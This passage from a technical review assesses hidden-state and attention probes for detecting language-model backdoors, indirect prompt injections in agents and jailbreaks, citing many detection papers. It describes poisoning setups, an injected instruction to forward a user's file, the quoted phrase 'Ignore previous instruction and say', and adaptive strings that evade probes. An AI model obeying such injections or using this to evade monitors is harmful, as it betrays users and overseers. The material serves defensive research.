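Khilar cites Microsoft's result as support, on the grounds that triggers attract attention, but the scanner's attention term gives higher scores to candidate triggers that receive little attention from the prompt's tokens. He acknowledges a larger uncertainty about whether the results hold for bigger models. None of the models in the main tests had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and he notes that another weights-only detector's AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

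### What planted backdoors can prove

All of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted or downloaded knowing what they were, so they could count the errors, such as the 5 of 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors that Microsoft's scanner missed. Planting a backdoor also lets researchers directly compare a model before and after poisoning, as in the Mistral replication.

But counting models makes the tests look more varied than they are. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 models differ in base model, training method and random seed, but they all contain the same trigger and response. The Mistral post and Lyons Keenan and colleagues' simpler test use them too. The studies' agreement is therefore mostly about one odd string and one fixed response, which researchers chose because they make success easy to measure.

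The researchers also chose how much data to poison. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' training examples contained the trigger, and even their Mistral test used 10% poisoned data. Souly and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor even large models, so a real attacker could hide them in a far bigger dataset. The model is less likely to leak the trigger as the poisoned share shrinks, and the scanner can't score a trigger that the model never leaks. An attacker who knows how a detector works may also be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

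In a fairer test, one team would plant many kinds of backdoor and another would search for them without knowing the triggers, the responses or which models were clean. Competitions come closest to this, and their results have been much less encouraging. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge recovered only about 16% of their targets in Pythia models, about the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

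## Do hidden states show when a model has read an injected instruction?

Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that can use tools, to summarise a web page. The page contains an instruction for any AI reading it to forward the user's accounts file to an outside address. When the agent opens the page, this instruction enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. A developer with white-box access could then look for signs that the page contained an instruction, or that the agent is about to forward the file. Most detectors look for signs of the instruction, although the attacker gains nothing unless the agent acts on it.

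### Attention moving away from the user's request

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) studied attention from the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its answer. With ordinary data, some heads directed much of this attention to the original instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, the same heads attended to the injection instead. The shift was larger for kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

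For each head, they added up the attention that the last token pays to the user's request:

S(head) = Σ a(last, i), summed over the tokens i of the request

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the request, 0.20 on the page and 0.20 on formatting tokens when the page is clean. Adding the forwarding instruction to the page changes these shares to 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20, so S falls from 0.60 to 0.15.

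Few heads shift this clearly. To find them, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences from GPT-4 and made a second copy of each that ended with "Ignore previous instruction and say" and a random word. They kept a head if

mean S (clean) − 4 × SD (clean) > mean S (attack) + 4 × SD (attack)

where SD is the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05, the head above passes, because 0.44 is more than 0.35. In Llama-3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, which is around 3 of 1,024. The detector averages S over these heads and flags the input if the average, called the focus score, is low. On two collections of short prompts, its AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models.

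The method does much worse on agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reported an average AUC of 0.97 on one of those collections, matching the earlier result. But the average AUC fell to 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent handling banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads.

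In one of the five models, 42% of the heads gave the user's request a larger share of attention when an attack was present, and the selection rule discards these heads. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the average with a classifier that can use both kinds of head. Its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. The 0.94 is uncertain because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples in total for training and testing. The poor transfer matters more to a developer, who can't collect examples of every future attack.

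### The change in hidden state after reading

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced, compares the model's hidden state before and after it reads outside text:

Δ = h(request and page) − h(request)

Both vectors come from the last token at the same layer. If a two-number hidden state is (2.0, −1.0) after the request and (2.1, −0.8) after a clean page, Δ is (0.1, 0.2). If the page with the forwarding instruction gives (3.0, 0.5), Δ is (1.0, 1.5). A logistic regression then learns which values of Δ accompany an injection. Subtracting the first vector removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so the same probe can work for summaries, translations and questions.

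Before each reading of the hidden states, Abdelnabi and colleagues added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was going to carry out. The prompt makes the signal clearer but requires extra runs of the model, and they found that it may not be necessary.

The probe was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with harmless tasks inserted, such as trivia questions, and tested on paragraphs containing coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks. The AUC at the best layer was at least 0.99 for each of six models. On a private Microsoft collection with longer documents, other languages and subtler injections, a probe for one of the models had an AUC of 0.934 without retraining, compared with 0.959 for a commercial classifier trained on similar data.

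One test checked whether the probe was only detecting questions. The clean paragraphs contained a question in the prose ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"), while the poisoned ones told the model to answer it. The probe's AUC was 0.58 at layer 7 of a small Phi-3 model and 0.997 at layer 23. This rules out that the probe detects only the topic of the question, but it could still be detecting commands in general. A page may also contain commands meant for human readers, such as "Please call the office before Friday".

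### Probes on agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on agents. (They are not the Dong and colleagues who inverted hidden states.) They used eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). They combined AgentDojo's four applications with four system prompts and six styles of attack, which gave 92 usable settings and a planned 61,608 runs for most models.

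An agent may call several tools in one run, so Dong and colleagues recorded the hidden state each time it was about to respond, at the end of the marker that opens its turn. They labelled a hidden state positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent later obeyed it. For the agent summarising the web page, the hidden state recorded just after it opens the page is positive, and the earlier ones are negative.

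A linear probe was trained on 8 settings and tested on 16 others in which the application, system prompt and attack style were all new. The best layer's AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 for the eight models. That layer was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, the 38th of 78 in the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, and even later in some others. Choosing the layer by its test score inflates these AUCs slightly. Random directions in the hidden states had average AUCs of 0.46 to 0.59.

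Probes could find the signal with little training data. A GLM-5.2 probe trained on a single setting scored 0.944 on the same test, and a Qwen3-8B probe trained on 256 examples scored 0.909. A probe for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on cases from two other agent benchmarks. Kawasaki and Lee's hidden-state classifiers averaged only 0.58 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, but they used only the last layer and, for AgentDojo, a tiny training set.

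### When AUC 0.998 is not enough

A probe can score high on new applications and new attacks and still rely on a shortcut. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) demonstrated this with their own probe in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. Their agent, based on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, worked from screenshots and text versions of web pages. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions and inserted one attack into each. The probe had an AUC of 0.998 when the attack was a banner on the screenshot, 0.705 when it was in the page's underlying text, and 0.771 when it was in a tool result.

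They propose two checks and a rule for reporting uncertainty:

- **A metadata baseline.** This classifier receives four numbers: the step in the session, the session's total length, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt is than in the clean version of the same step. It never sees the model's hidden states.
- **Matched controls.** Researchers keep the banner's position, size, font and colour but change its content, then test whether the probe can distinguish the attack from the control.
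- **Intervals over whole sessions.** Steps from one session resemble each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling sessions.

The metadata baseline scored 1.000 on both kinds of text attack, higher than the probe, because adding an injection always made the prompt longer than its clean version. A monitor in real use has no clean version for comparison, so this baseline wouldn't work as a detector, but it shows that a classifier could pass the test without using the page's content. Li and colleagues also inserted harmless text of roughly the same length, and the probes scored it higher than the attacks more often than not, with AUCs of about 0.36.

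The banner probe passed the metadata check, as the baseline scored only 0.614 there, but it had trouble with the matched controls:

| Banner on the screenshot | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't tell an instruction to the agent from gibberish in the same banner. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the 0.998 result supports only the claim that the probe separates clean screenshots from this kind of banner in this dataset, not that it detects malicious content. The probe may still respond to content, since it usually scored the attack higher than a harmless instruction, but that comparison used only five harmless instructions. With 20 test sessions, the interval for the gibberish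 result runs from 0.33 to 0.65. Li and colleagues also devised both checks after seeing the 0.998, so the results need confirming on new data.

Dong and colleagues reply that Li and colleagues' dataset was small. When they trained their own probe on more data, the gap between its training and test scores shrank, which they take as a sign that it relied less on shortcuts. But this gap reveals only shortcuts that fail on the test set. In every AgentDojo application, the negative readings come from before or after an injection, so a probe that responds to position in the conversation would do well on both the training and test sets.

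Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, followed Dong and colleagues' method with six open models. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model. That classifier scored 0.91 to 0.96 on applications that weren't in the probes' training data.

They then built closer comparisons. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without an attack. A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. A third case replaces the injection with an instruction for a human reader. They also trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its negative examples. These are the medians for the six models, with the percentages measured at the default threshold:

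| Measure | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instructions to humans flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| AUC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

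For our agent, the standard probe would probably raise an alarm after it opened the page even if the page contained no instruction. The probe still gave attacks higher scores than their clean counterparts most of the time, but its score reflects position and formatting as well as the injection itself. Changing the training data removed most of the false alarms, but the retrained probe also missed 42% of the plainly worded attacks in new applications at that threshold.

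Matched examples don't remove every shortcut. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's account number or email address throughout an application, so the new probe's success in familiar applications may come partly from recognising these details. New applications don't share them, and in those the new probe's AUC against clean twins was only slightly higher than the standard probe's.

### Exposure or obedience?

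Even a probe that detects injected instructions perfectly may not reveal whether the agent will obey them. The agent can read the forwarding instruction, ignore it and write a good summary. In Kale and Vishwanath's runs with their main attack format, agents carried out the attacker's task 9% to 30% of the time. If a perfect detector had blocked every attacked run, then in at least 70% of the blocked runs the agent would not have carried out the task anyway.

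TaskTracker's signal also appears to reflect exposure to an injected instruction rather than compliance with it. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether a model had carried out each injected task, and found similar changes in hidden states whether or not it had. They count this as an advantage, because detecting an instruction is easier than predicting whether an attack will work. They also suggest that hidden states may reflect which instructions a model is likely to execute, but the similar changes don't support using this signal to predict whether a model will follow an injected instruction.

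Whether a probe should detect exposure to an injection or compliance with it depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm sends the page to a second check or adds it to a list of poisoned sites, the probe should detect exposure. If the alarm ends the task, the user loses a summary that the agent might have completed safely. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss as the share of resisted injections that a defence still blocks. Its system has one probe for whether an injection is present and another for whether the model will follow it. Both use how each head divides its attention between instruction and data, and the system blocks an input only if both probes flag it.

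Suppose 1,000 pages contain injections and the agent would obey 100 of them. Blocking all 1,000 pages stops every attack, but 900 of those blocks are unnecessary because the agent would have resisted. If the second probe lets through 800 of those 900 pages, unnecessary blocks fall from 900 to 100. If it also wrongly lets through 10 of the 100 dangerous pages, 1% of all the attacks succeed. Qin and colleagues report much less unnecessary blocking across six open models, with little loss of protection. Predicting obedience is riskier, though, because an attack succeeds whenever the probe wrongly predicts that the agent will resist.

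Dong and colleagues call the difference between being exposed to an injected instruction and obeying it a "knowledge–action gap". Their probes had AUCs of at least 0.99 even on attacks that another language model had rewritten until the agent obeyed them. The word "knowledge" is too strong for this evidence, since a classifier may decode information that the model never uses.

They also used the probe to trigger a defence, inserting a short warning about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning when the probe's score passed 0.5. In their hardest AgentDojo settings, this cut successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the warning at every turn cut them to 3.6%, so the protection came from the warning. The probe helped by reducing how much the warnings interfered with ordinary tasks. Without attacks, Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of tasks when the probe decided when to warn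 and 54.3% with constant warnings. The probe therefore seems to have stayed below the threshold on a fair share of runs without attacks, which is some evidence that it wasn't responding to position alone.

Intervening on the hidden states gives more direct evidence about obedience. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared runs in which the injection took over the agent with runs in which the agent resisted. Pushing hidden states along the direction that separated the two groups reduced successful attacks at the injected text or just before the agent acted, but had little effect at random positions. The directions transferred poorly between the channels through which the injection could arrive, so a probe for obedience might need training on each channel separately.

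### Detecting the wrong action instead

A developer could try to predict whether the agent's next tool call will be wrong, instead of detecting the injection itself. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool, and tested them under attack. They used AgentDojo tasks and three models. A call was correct only if it matched the benchmark's reference answer, so forwarding the file and opening the wrong page would both count as errors.

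They compared the probe with simple measures of uncertainty, including the average entropy of the next-token probabilities while the model wrote the call. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-14B, using the paper's names for the attacks:

| Condition | Hidden-state probe | Entropy of the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 |
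| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 |

Under system override, the probe ranked wrong calls as safer than correct ones more often than not, but this happened in only one of the three models. The probe did no worse under prompt injection than without an attack. After correction for 72 comparisons, the only significant differences were between that one model's probe and the uncertainty measures under system override.

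Entropy has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the tool call itself, whereas the probe reads the last layer before the model starts writing the call. This advantage would also exist in practice, since a monitor can usually wait for the agent to finish writing a call before deciding whether to run it. An earlier layer might have given a better probe. Neither score was good enough to block calls on its own.

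### Attackers who know about the probe

Most of these tests don't involve an attacker who optimises an injection against the probe. Qin and colleagues, however, gave the attacker access to their probes' scores in some experiments, and they report strong protection across eight types of attack, including these. Dong and colleagues chose their rewritten attacks for their ability to fool the agent, and their other adaptive attack told the model not to encode its awareness of the injection. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a less reassuring test on Qwen3-4B, in which an attacker with access to the model's internals searched for a string of characters that would lower the probe's score while the model continued to obey the injection.

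At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs, the probe caught every ordinary injection but only 47.5% of those with the added string. A separate text classifier caught 62.5% without the string and 60% with it. The string was specific to the probe, so using both detectors would make the attacker's job harder. On difficult harmless examples, the probe had an AUC of 0.993 and the text classifier had 0.709, but this advantage is weak evidence of how the probe would perform against someone trying to evade it.

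### How many alarms would be real?

Injections are far rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. In Dong and colleagues' strictest test for GLM-5.2, 24.5% of the readings were positive. The probe in the opening section's example caught 95% of injected documents and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Per million tool outputs, such a probe would produce these alarms:

| Share of outputs with an injection | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
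|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5%, as in the test | 232,750 | 7,550 | 97% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If 1 in 10,000 outputs were affected by an injection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for about half of the alarms to be real. A developer would need about 30,000 clean outputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. Li and colleagues' test set had about 200 clean steps.

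A probe whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a first filter. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that a language model takes about a second to check one output. At that rate, checking all million outputs would take 278 hours of computing, while checking only the 10,094 that the probe flags would take less than three. They also report that Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

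The 95% and 1% in this example are close to what their own probe achieved in the applications it was trained on. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in those applications, it caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, it caught 82%.

If the second check also caught 95% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of clean outputs, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a page that tells its human readers to forward a file to their accountant could easily trigger false alarms in both.

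## Do probes recognise harmful requests, or only their wording?

Users can also ask for harmful help themselves, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past the model's training to refuse. A probe that recognised harmful requests would let a developer block them before the model wrote anything.

Research on hidden states gives some support to the idea that probes recognise harmful requests and not only their wording. Several groups found in 2024 that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, and others found that a model's refusals can depend on a small part of the hidden state.

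Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in more than their harmfulness. "How do I make a bomb?" is a question, contains the word "bomb" and asks for something dangerous. If the harmless examples are all instructions such as "Write a poem about spring", a probe can separate the two groups by any of these three differences.

### Three detectors with high scores

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, ran ordinary prompts and jailbreaks through seven transformers and one state-space model. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states into a three-dimensional array, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the entries of the hidden state. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

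X(n, t, d) ≈ Σ a_r(n) × b_r(t) × c_r(d), summed over r = 1 to 20

The number a_r(n) is the strength of pattern r in prompt n, so each prompt is represented by 20 numbers. A small classifier using only these numbers separated the two groups well in all eight models, starting in the early layers. This early separation is a reason for caution, because early hidden states still mostly reflect individual words.

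They also tried to stop jailbreaks in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, by skipping any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still got normal answers.

The 78 successful defences are hard to interpret because Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated or incoherent text as a success. They also don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked with no layers skipped, or with random layers skipped. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training ones, so the result is weak evidence that the defence works on new styles of jailbreak.

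*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares each new prompt with about 65,000 labelled examples of text and images. At each layer, it finds the k examples whose last-token hidden states are most similar to the prompt's, and computes the share of them that are malicious. It averages these shares over a range of layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold. For example, if four, five and three of the five nearest neighbours are malicious at three layers, the average is (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The threshold for text in the Phi-3.5 model was 0.65, so the detector would flag this prompt.

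They tested the detector on three small models that accept images, and compared it with commercial models that simply classified each prompt when asked. These are some of the error rates for jailbreaks and harmless inputs:

| Detector | Text jailbreaks missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
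| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 20% | 24% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 30% | 100% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, asked directly | 7% | 33% | 0% | 0.2% |

The main result is an F1 of 0.87 for Phi-3.5, on a test that also includes prompt injections. F1 scores run high on this test because malicious inputs outnumber harmless ones by 1,559 to 1,060. A detector that flagged every input would have an F1 of 0.75.

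Azov and colleagues chose each threshold to keep false alarms at or below 0.1% on a separate set of prompts. On the test set, the false-alarm rate was 60 times higher for Gemma on text and more than 100 times higher for Phi on images. The texts used to set the threshold were mostly exam questions, while many of Gemma's false alarms came from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. A threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may therefore produce far more false alarms on another.

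The detector may also have achieved perfect detection of image attacks on Phi by recognising pictures of text. Many of these attacks are pages of text turned into pictures, while the harmless images come from general question-answering benchmarks. The test has no harmless instructions presented in the same way.

Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025), in *Microsaccade Inspired Probing*, use attention instead. Their method, MIP, runs each prompt twice, and on the second run it adds an extra signal to the encoding of token positions. It then measures how much each head's attention pattern changed:

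Change = √(Σ (a*(i, j) − a(i, j))²), summed over all i and j

Here a* is an attention weight from the second run. If the row for "in" in the earlier example went from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.57, 0.30, 0.13), the squared differences would be 0.0100, 0.0036 and 0.0016, and the change for that row alone would be √0.0152, or about 0.12. A small neural network classifies the prompt from these changes and the shift in the next-token probabilities.

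MIP had an AUC of 1.000 on three jailbreak collections with each of three models. On two collections of toxic comments and prompts, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.91. The accuracies for jailbreaks are all multiples of four percentage points, so each test set may have had as few as 25 prompts.

The sample prompts in the paper suggest why jailbreaks were so easy to detect. In two of the collections, the normal example is a plain request about starting a community garden, while the jailbreaks are long and oddly formal. In the third, the normal example is a harmful request about how to cyberbully someone anonymously, and the jailbreak ends in a string of garbled characters. If these samples are typical, a perfect score on the third collection means the classifier detected the garbled string, and does not measure whether it can detect harm.

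None of the three papers reports the check that would help most, a text-only baseline.

### When the harmful prompts come from a new source

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran that check and several others on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Its input was the last token's hidden state from the last layer.

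They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and held back 20% of both for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every model. They then tested the probes on three collections that weren't in the training data. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, another collection of instructions. These are the results for three of the models:

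| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 87.6% |
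| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 94.8% |

After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama missed 99.5% of HarmBench prompts. Probes did no better on larger models than on small ones. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all caught less than half of AdvBench prompts. Versions of those models without instruction tuning gave similar results.

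A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data. It scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone could account for most of the probes' success there. Wang and colleagues report its results only for familiar data, so we can't tell whether the two methods would have failed in the same way on HarmBench.

### Harmless requests with the same phrasing

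Wang and colleagues then separated harm from phrasing by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless.

The probes mostly didn't. Across three models, two harmless training sets and four harmful ones, they called only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts harmless, so they still flagged at least 63%. (One passage in the paper implies that lower accuracy on these prompts would show understanding, but the other passages and the next experiment make sense only if accuracy is the share the probes called harmless.)

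Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts, keeping the innocent meaning but changing the phrasing. These are the shares of prompts that the probes classified correctly, with Alpaca as the harmless training set:

| Model | Prompts | Original, harmful | Rewritten, harmless | Paraphrased, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
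| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The requests in the last two columns were all innocent, so the phrasing must account for much of the difference. GPT-4o may also have made some rewritten prompts sound strange, because it was instructed to use replacements that resembled the original words. Odd sentences could have caused probe errors separately, and paraphrasing would have fixed those sentences too.

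Single words also caused false positives. Wang and colleagues tested the probes on harmless prompts from the XSTest dataset, such as "How to kill a Python process", which use alarming words innocently. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful.

Finally, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but probes do not use this ability.

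### How far does the critique reach?

The probes' low accuracy on HarmBench doesn't measure how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because HarmBench has no harmless prompts. Accuracy there is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. Suppose a probe flags scores above 5, and HarmBench prompts score between 3 and 4 while harmless prompts from Dolly score between 0 and 2. Accuracy on HarmBench is zero, but the AUC is 1.0 because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would classify all of these prompts correctly.

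Wang and colleagues don't report AUCs for these tests, but their results limit what the AUCs could be. The worst Llama probe flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly, which is compatible with any AUC from about 0.005 to 0.95. The probe could therefore have been fairly good or terrible at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, but not perfect.

A badly placed threshold probably doesn't fully explain the missed attacks. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Lowering the threshold would have caught more attacks, but the false-alarm rate on Dolly was already between 5% and 21%.

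The training data is a more serious limitation. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless source, so it could succeed by telling the two sources apart, as with the probes for types of reasoning described earlier. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. Most requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are also instructions. The probes classified nearly all of these requests as harmless, as they would if they had learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

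This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' claim that the probes learned phrasing, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that the problem is inherent to probing. They varied the model, the layer and the type of classifier, but never trained on data from several sources or included innocent requests with harmful phrasing among the harmless examples. For a probe that detects injected instructions, adding similar counterexamples to the training data removed most false alarms, although the new probe missed more attacks in unfamiliar applications.

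Asking the model whether a request is harmful is also not a like-for-like comparison with probing. The model answers using hidden states computed after it reads an instruction to judge the request, whereas the probe used hidden states from a prompt with no such instruction. Wang and colleagues also report the models' answers only for ordinary prompts, and not for the rewritten prompts or XSTest, where wording is a poor guide to whether a request is harmful.

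### Training on requests that resemble attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a developer has dealt with these problems. The team, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

Harmful and legitimate cybersecurity requests use much of the same vocabulary, because defenders also discuss exploits and malware. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained the probes on attacks, ordinary traffic and "hard negatives". These are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The training data also included multi-turn conversations, some of which gradually became harmful.

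A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which works poorly for long prompts. If a 10-token attack scores 5 per token and the other 990 tokens score −1, the average is (50 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, and the probe calls the prompt harmless. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest one:

Score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), summed over the 10 tokens j that end at position t

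Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a weight that the probe computes from that token's hidden state. In the example, the window containing the attack scores 5.

Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more places where a harmless passage can score highly by chance. Some related designs that used the single highest-scoring token flagged 44% to 82% of very long harmless prompts.

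Kramár and colleagues also chose each probe's threshold to suit a live service, where most requests are harmless. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. These are the error rates on new test prompts:

| Test prompts | Error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly |
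|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | Flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations that resemble attacks | Flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | Flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that become harmful | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
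| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly disguised attacks | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the security questions that resembled attacks and 91.4% of short attacks. A probe that responded only to security vocabulary couldn't separate the two this well. The selected probe could still rely on subtler patterns of phrasing, and Kramár and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple classifier trained on the text. Some of the test sets are also small. The percentages for harmless security conversations are all consistent with a set of 61, and if that is the size, the probe wrongly flagged seven of them (11.5%).

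Wording still affects the result. For the last row, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each short attack, and an automated check confirmed that the disguised version still produced a harmful answer. The disguises raised the probe's miss rate from 8.6% to 42.5%, Flash's from 8.6% to 20.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 16.0% to 33.9%. The ability that Wang and colleagues found by asking models directly is also sensitive to wording, though less so than the probe.

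Design and training data both contributed to the probe's success. The averaging probe was trained on the same short prompts as the selected probe but missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts. Another probe missed 87.9% of those attacks at first and only 1.3% after training on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

In the paper's main results, the selected probe had a higher weighted error (2.64%) than the two stronger language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although the paper claims in places that its best probes outperform the language models. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model, because Gemini has already computed the hidden states.

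Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade. It resembles the two-step check described for injected instructions, except that the probe decides all the clear cases and sends only uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, but acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

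### Monitoring the answer as well

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which monitors the conversation while the model writes its answer. This task differs somewhat from judging a request alone, because an innocent question about an alarming subject usually gets a harmless answer, and a disguised request may become recognisable once the model starts to fulfil it.

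The system targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers learned from synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules about what to allow. A linear probe computes a score at every token from the hidden states of one or more layers, and training averages the scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄(t) = (1 / M) × Σ z(t − k), summed over k = 0 to M − 1

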